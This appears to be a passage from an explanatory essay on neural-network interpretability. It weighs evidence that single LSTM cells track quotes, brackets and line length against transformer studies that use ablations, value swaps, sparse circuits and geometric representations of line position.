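The last column is calculated from the scores, and Korznikov and colleagues do not report it. The calculation assumes that every readable neuron scores 1.0 and every other neuron 0.5. The same averages could arise if every neuron were slightly predictable and none fully predictable. The scores show that the sparse model's neurons are much easier to describe, but they do not show what share of them is readable.

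Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons of the sparse model by hand. They found a specific concept for each one, such as verbs of planning, loud noises, or the moral at the end of a story. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the true share still extends down to about 83%. The neurons appear more interpretable by hand inspection than by the automatic score, perhaps because a person reading the passages where a neuron is active sees what they have in common but not how often the same thing occurs when the neuron is inactive.

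The automatic score has a milder form of this weakness, since the neuron is active in half of the examples. If a neuron is active in one passage out of 100, and its description correctly sorts 90% of both active and silent passages, the score is 0.9. But in ordinary text, the description would fit about 11 of every 100 passages, and the neuron would be active in only about one of them.

Comparing with a random network also differs from comparing with random guessing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained and random networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few "latents" from a large set, and scored 100 latents from each instead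 of scoring neurons. They did this for the trained models and for copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

In many settings, the scores were similar. The random copies did noticeably worse among small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each word received a new random code every time it appeared, so the network had no consistent input to respond to.

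Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct words or word pieces activated each latent. Latents in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few, while those in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. A description such as "active on the word *dog*" is easy to write and predicts well, but a network needs almost no learning to have a latent that fits it. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend routinely comparing trained networks with randomized ones and measuring how abstract the features are.

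For character-level LSTMs, such a measure would favour the cells that make the 2015 study interesting. A quote cell is on for nearly every letter, so no single character explains it. But an automatic description might miss the quote cell if the language model receives only short excerpts around the cell's highest values. The opening quotation mark may lie 200 characters before the excerpt begins, and the excerpt would look like ordinary prose.

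## Is the information held in one place?

Even if a quote cell tracks every quotation in a text, the network may also record open quotations elsewhere and use that record for its predictions. The coloured passages of Karpathy and colleagues can't show whether it does. Karpathy warned that the hidden state is "largely distributed", so a readable cell may be one of hundreds that contribute. Similarly, Donnelly and Roegiest found that a classifier without access to the sentiment unit did almost as well using the other units.

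To find out which record the network uses, a researcher has to change a cell's value while the network is reading and see how this affects its predictions.

### Changing a cell inside a quotation

Suppose an LSTM reads the same 50 characters of dialogue twice, once after an opening quotation mark and once without it. When the sentence ends, a closing quotation mark is likely in the first run and unlikely in the second. A researcher then repeats the first run but, just before the sentence ends, replaces the quote cell's c and h with their values from the second run. In another repeat, the researcher replaces c and h in all the other cells instead. The table gives the possible effects on the probability of a closing mark.

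| Quote cell replaced | All other cells replaced | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays high | The prediction depends on the quote cell |
| Stays high | Falls | The prediction depends on other cells |
| Stays high | Stays high | Either record is enough |
| Falls | Falls | The prediction needs both |

If the LSTM also tracks quotes elsewhere and either record is enough on its own, removing the quote cell has no effect, even though the cell holds the information. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a cell is useless.

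The other cells may also reverse the change. A cell's gates depend on the whole hidden state h from the previous step, so if the quote cell returns to its "inside" value within a few characters, the network must have restored it from information held elsewhere in the network. Holding the quote cell at the new value until the end of the quotation would prevent this.

Most ablations set a cell to zero or to its average instead of giving it the opposite value. If a cell is at +1 inside quotations and −1 outside, zero represents neither state and may never have occurred in training. If 30% of the text is dialogue, the cell's average is −0.4, which is closer to the "outside" value. Setting the cell to its average would look harmful inside quotations and fairly harmless in narration.

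*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) shows how much the choice between ablating neurons and shifting their values can matter in transformers. In most settings, ablating about 400 neurons in an early layer did not change the error rate. In one test on Spanish grammatical gender, ablating 50 selected neurons caused errors on 1% of words and never produced the right word in the wrong gender. Shifting 50 neurons picked by the same ranking towards the other gender caused errors on 49% of words, and 37% came out as the right word in the wrong gender.

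Nobody seems to have published either kind of test on a quote, line or bracket cell in a character-level LSTM. The closest experiment is by Radford and colleagues, who held the sentiment unit at a fixed value while their network generated reviews. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* examines a character-level LSTM but reports ablations only on a word-level one.

### Ablations in word-level LSTMs

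The best evidence that a single LSTM cell can be necessary comes from subject-verb agreement. In "The key near the cabinets is", the network has to remember that "key" is singular after reading the plural "cabinets". *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* reports ablating cells one at a time in a network with two layers of 650 cells. Removing cell 776 made the network much worse on plural subjects, and removing cell 988 made it much worse on singular ones. Only these two removals consistently reduced performance to about chance when a noun of the opposite number came between subject and verb.

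This result suggests that passages for testing a quote cell should contain as few other clues to dialogue as possible. If the noun between the subject and the verb has the same number as the subject, the network can often get the verb right from that noun, and the ablation may seem harmless. Similarly, the network may be able to tell from words such as "you" and "I" that a passage is dialogue.

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes a procedure that would suit the 2015 networks. The researchers ablated each of 1,300 units separately, ranked them by the damage this caused, and then ablated the top two together, the top three, and so on up to ten. For the 723 cells of the best *War and Peace* LSTM, this would take 723 runs plus a few more for the groups. It could still miss two cells that back each other up, because removing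 either one alone does no damage, so neither would rank highly.

Ablating a cell also changes the cells it influences. In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, units with longer memories tended to have a larger number of strong connections to the gates of other units, in both the word-level network (a correlation of 0.31) and the character-level one (0.24). Ablating nine densely connected "controller" units in the word-level network lowered its accuracy throughout the sentence, while ablating ten "integrator" units, which had the longest memories, lowered accuracy only on the last words. So if ablating a quote cell made the closing mark less likely, the cell could have been affecting the output directly or through other cells' gates.

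In the same study, most units in the word-level network kept almost no trace of the previous sentence after a full stop. If character-level networks behave the same way, only a few cells could keep track of an open quotation from one sentence to the next, so there would probably be few backup copies of that information in long quotations.

### Attention and the residual stream

Researchers have run many more interventions on transformers, including some on quotes, brackets and line length. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words, and builds up a vector for each one. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, each layer updates a token's vector r like this:

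```
r_new = r_old + a + m
```

This running sum is the residual stream. The term m comes from an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The term a comes from attention, the only step that moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from every token so far. The better a token's key matches the query, the more weight its value gets in the head's output. The weights sum to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values.

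An LSTM has to keep a fact in its cell state c until it is needed, but a transformer can leave the fact in an earlier token's vector and fetch it later with a suitable query.

Arora and colleagues also studied subject-verb agreement, in Llama 3.1 8B, an open transformer with 8 billion weights. When they fixed all but about 200 of its MLP neurons at their average values, the model preserved the behaviour almost completely. That is a tiny share of the model's neurons, but far more than the two cells in the LSTM. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the 200 include neurons that help to recognize the subject or choose the verb, and a neuron is counted again for each token at which it matters.

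### Closing a string

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a network is less able to spread one fact over many neurons.

They tested the models on 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 (a typical probability of 86% for the right answer) with the rest of the network fixed at its average values.

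In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For `print("hello`, the circuit works as follows:

1. At the token `("`, one neuron in the first MLP acts as a quote detector. It is positive for both double and single opening marks.
2. A second neuron in the same MLP acts as a quote-type classifier. It is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
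3. At the end of the string, a head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. It therefore attends to the opening mark, copies its type, and makes the matching closing mark more likely.

The circuit has 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and nine connections between them. Across their tasks, Gao and colleagues also ablated only the circuits, leaving everything else running, and performance dropped severely. Neither test has been done on the 2015 cells.

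However, this circuit's task is only to predict which kind of mark should close a string, while a quote cell in *War and Peace*, like the 2015 one, has to record whether a quotation is open at all. To do the same by looking back, a transformer would also need to distinguish opening marks that still need closing from those that have already been closed.

The circuit is also small partly because of how the model was trained. At the same loss, circuits in an ordinary dense transformer were about 16 times larger on average. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. They gave the dense model a double-quoted string and changed its activations to correspond to a single quote in the sparse model's type channel. This steeply raised the probability of a single closing quote.

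The dense model therefore uses a representation of quote type that a researcher can change. The change was a pattern across the model's activations rather than the value of one neuron, so the information can be easy to control without being in a single coordinate.

### Counting brackets by averaging

In another task, the model has to close a Python list with either one bracket or two. A flat list such as `[1, 2` needs one, and a nested list such as `[1, [2, 3` needs two.

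The circuit marks every opening square bracket with a high value. A head in layer 2 attends about equally to every token, so its output is the average of these values over the whole context. This average serves as the list's depth. A head in layer 4 then makes two closing brackets likely only if the average exceeds a threshold. Unlike the constructed depth cell, the circuit as described doesn't subtract anything at a closing bracket.

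An average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. In the invented examples below, each opening bracket has the value 1, every other token has 0, and the threshold is 0.15.

| Context | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted closing brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (right) |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two (wrong) |
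| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues found both failures in the real model. An unmatched bracket in a code comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets, and a long enough nested list made it predict only one closing bracket. The failure on long lists also occurred in dense models of similar ability, so it isn't unique to sparse training.

These predictions are strong evidence for the proposed mechanism, because Gao and colleagues derived them from the circuit instead of fitting an explanation to known errors. Nobody has used any of the cells reported in 2015 to predict a new mistake in this way.

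A leaky LSTM counter would also fail on a long list, so that failure alone can't distinguish the two mechanisms. Adding harmless code before the list could distinguish them, because the extra tokens would lower the transformer's average, while an LSTM depth cell would still be at zero when the list began.

The transformer writes its estimate of nesting depth into one channel of the residual stream at every token. If a page of text were coloured by this channel's value, it might look much like one coloured by the 2015 LSTM's depth cell, with brighter colours inside nested lists. But the transformer calculates each value afresh from the whole context, whereas the LSTM updates the value it already has.

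### Many parts for one bracket

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, traced bracket closing in an ordinary dense transformer with four layers and 67 million weights. They split its weight matrices into about 10,000 active subcomponents, simple pieces that add up to the original weights, then looked for the ones the model needs to predict `>` after `< u , v`. The intact model gives `>` a probability of 0.547.

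The search kept 158 subcomponents, but two of them had an especially large effect on the output:

| Removed from the model | Probability of `>` |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| The layer 3 subcomponent | 0.158 |
| The layer 2 subcomponent | 0.243 |
| Both | 0.046 |

With both missing, the model moved probability to other symbols such as `)`. It therefore still had information that something needed closing, but not about which kind of bracket. Removing the output of the relevant layer 2 attention pieces had a similar effect, raising the probability of `)` from 0.079 to 0.279. This model seems to store the fact that a bracket is open at least partly separately from the fact that it is an angle bracket. An LSTM could likewise lose the type of an open bracket and keep the depth.

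Bushnaq and colleagues also found a circuit of only 14 subcomponents that predicts `>` correctly when everything else is off. It fails completely in a harsher test that restores other parts of the model in whatever combination does the most damage. The 14 subcomponents are enough to produce the answer, but others normally suppress competing predictions.

Simple ablations can mislead in the other direction too. Removing the layer 1 attention output from the 158-piece circuit, with everything else off, left the probability of `>` at about 1, but removing the same pieces from the intact model reduced it to 0.015. A quote cell should therefore be ablated with the rest of the LSTM running normally.

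All these figures come from one short prompt, so the number 158 may not be typical. But they show that a few parts can have a large effect on a prediction even when many others contribute to it.

### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic first published in October 2025, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. This is harder for a transformer like Haiku than for a character-level LSTM, because Haiku reads tokens of different lengths and has to learn how many characters each one contains and add them up. It also has to infer the width from earlier lines. Gurnee and colleagues tested widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model broke lines in the right places with high probability.

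They first fitted a linear probe, which estimates the number of characters since the last newline as a weighted sum of the residual stream's coordinates. After layer 1, the probe had an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be a perfect fit. This suggests, but does not prove, that the model stores the count as a single number that grows along one direction.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's residual stream at each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Using a separate dictionary-learning method, the researchers found ten features that covered overlapping stretches of the curve. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. At most counts two were active, and their relative strengths gave the position more precisely.

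A curve has two advantages over a straight line. It keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without needing very large values for high counts. It also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares a query with a key by multiplying their coordinates and adding the results. If the count and the width were single numbers, the head could only multiply them:

| Count | Width | Characters left | Product of the two numbers | Product on a circle |
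|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 2,250 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 | −0.17 |

The single-number product is larger for the line that is further from its end. The last column places the count and the width on a circle, at 2 degrees per character, so the product is the cosine of the angle between them and is high only when the count is close to the width. Haiku's "boundary heads" similarly rotate the curve for the count so that it lines up with the curve for the width a few characters before the end. One head's output doesn't distinguish 5 characters left from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

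The model then has to compare the space left with the predicted length of the next word. Late in the network, these two quantities are represented in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. The same uncertainty about the next word applied to the 2015 LSTM, but nobody has looked for a cell that represents the word's length.

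### Testing the count

Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions representing the count from an early layer by setting them to zero. The loss rose substantially only where the next token was a newline. As a baseline, they removed the same number of random dimensions.

The researchers also swapped one count for another, which is the transformer version of giving a quote cell its opposite value. In their main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has reached 42, and the next word, "aluminum" with its full stop, needs ten more, so the model should predict a newline. The researchers subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for a different count. Doing this within the six dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

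Several heads compute the count together. Five heads in the first layer estimate it with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Each first-layer head attends to the last newline for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over more recent ones. This pattern gives a rough estimate of the count, based on about four characters per token, which the head corrects for long or short tokens. Each head's estimate lies almost on a straight line, and the curve appears only when the model adds the estimates together.

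Gurnee and colleagues found that they could disrupt the model's prediction by drawing the heads' attention away from the newline. Some of these heads also attend to `@@`, which marks the start of a section in a file of code changes. When the researchers inserted `@@` into the aluminum example without changing the line length, the heads attended to both `@@` and the newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Most of the 180 two-character insertions they tested had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and insertions that drew more attention away from the newline tended to be more disruptive.

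A similar search might expose errors in an LSTM's line cell. If some character other than a newline partly resets the cell, inserting that character mid-line should delay the next line break. A researcher could find candidates by listing the characters at which the cell's forget gate drops.

### Repairing the count in Llama

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar curve in Llama 3.1 8B. A linear probe worked best at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86. Three dimensions captured 96.8% of the variation in the average activations, which formed a rough helix. Removing these dimensions sharply increased the error in the position of line breaks, while removing three random ones had little or no effect.

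Todd and colleagues then tried to improve the model by bringing its layer 5 activations closer to an ideal helix. They trained a small set of additional weights to do this, without using correct line breaks as training targets. For comparison, they trained another set in the usual way, on correct line breaks. The table gives the average error over widths of up to 300 characters, and how closely the activations fit an ideal helix.

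| Model | Error in characters | Fit to a helix (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained on the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Training only the helix nearly halved the error, which supports the idea that the model uses it. But the model trained on line breaks did better with a much less regular helix, so the helix's shape can't be the only thing that matters.

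In a further test, Todd and colleagues copied the improved values of the three helix dimensions into the original model and changed nothing else. The error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Copying activations from a different low-dimensional subspace or from later layers recovered much more of the improvement. Training on the helix had therefore also changed other parts of the model's activity, and most of the benefit came from those changes.

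The helix is thus necessary for accurate line breaks, but correcting it isn't sufficient to fix them. The same could be true of an LSTM's line cell. If ablating the cell ruined line-break predictions, this wouldn't show that the cell contained everything the network needed to make them.

### Carrying a state forward or looking back

An LSTM's cell state c and hidden state h at a given character contain everything it retains from the earlier text. If a researcher replaced all of these values in the middle of a quotation, the network would lose its record of the opening mark and would have only later text to indicate that the passage was dialogue. If the researcher instead replaced a transformer's activations at one token in the middle of the quotation, later tokens could still attend to the opening mark directly.

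The LSTM therefore has to preserve some record of an open quotation through the update at every character. A transformer can retrieve the information when it is needed, but it must keep vectors for all the earlier tokens and can't use tokens outside its context, which was 256 tokens long in most of the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

Transformers also pass information forward, so the difference isn't absolute. In the bracket study by Bushnaq and colleagues, layer 1 attention moved information about `<` to a later token, where it helped form the query that layer 2 used to search for an opening bracket. One layer 1 subcomponent was active mainly while an angle bracket was open, much like an LSTM cell that tracks brackets.

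An LSTM gates each cell separately, which favours storing a fact in one cell. The residual stream has no such gates, so there is little reason for a count to line up with one of its coordinates. The character-level LSTM also has an easier counting task, because every step adds exactly one character. Haiku's use of six dimensions and many heads is therefore weak evidence that the 2015 LSTM spread its count in the same way.

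The transformer results show that a good fit to a single quantity can be misleading. In Llama's helix, two dimensions rotate as the line gets longer, while the third rises almost steadily. The third would look like a complete line counter to a researcher who found only that one. The 2015 line cell could be the steady part of a similar pattern, in which other cells rise and fall at particular positions in the line. The pattern could easily look like noise in text coloured by one of those cells.

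The analysis used on Haiku and Llama would also work on the LSTM. It would involve averaging every cell's value at each position in the line, over thousands of lines, and then counting the dimensions needed to describe how the averages change. If nearly all the variation were in the line cell, the network would have little other information about position. If the averages formed a curve across many cells, one could swap the values for position 30 with those for position 65, first in the line cell alone and then along the whole curve. Comparing the effects would show how much the prediction depends on the one readable cell.
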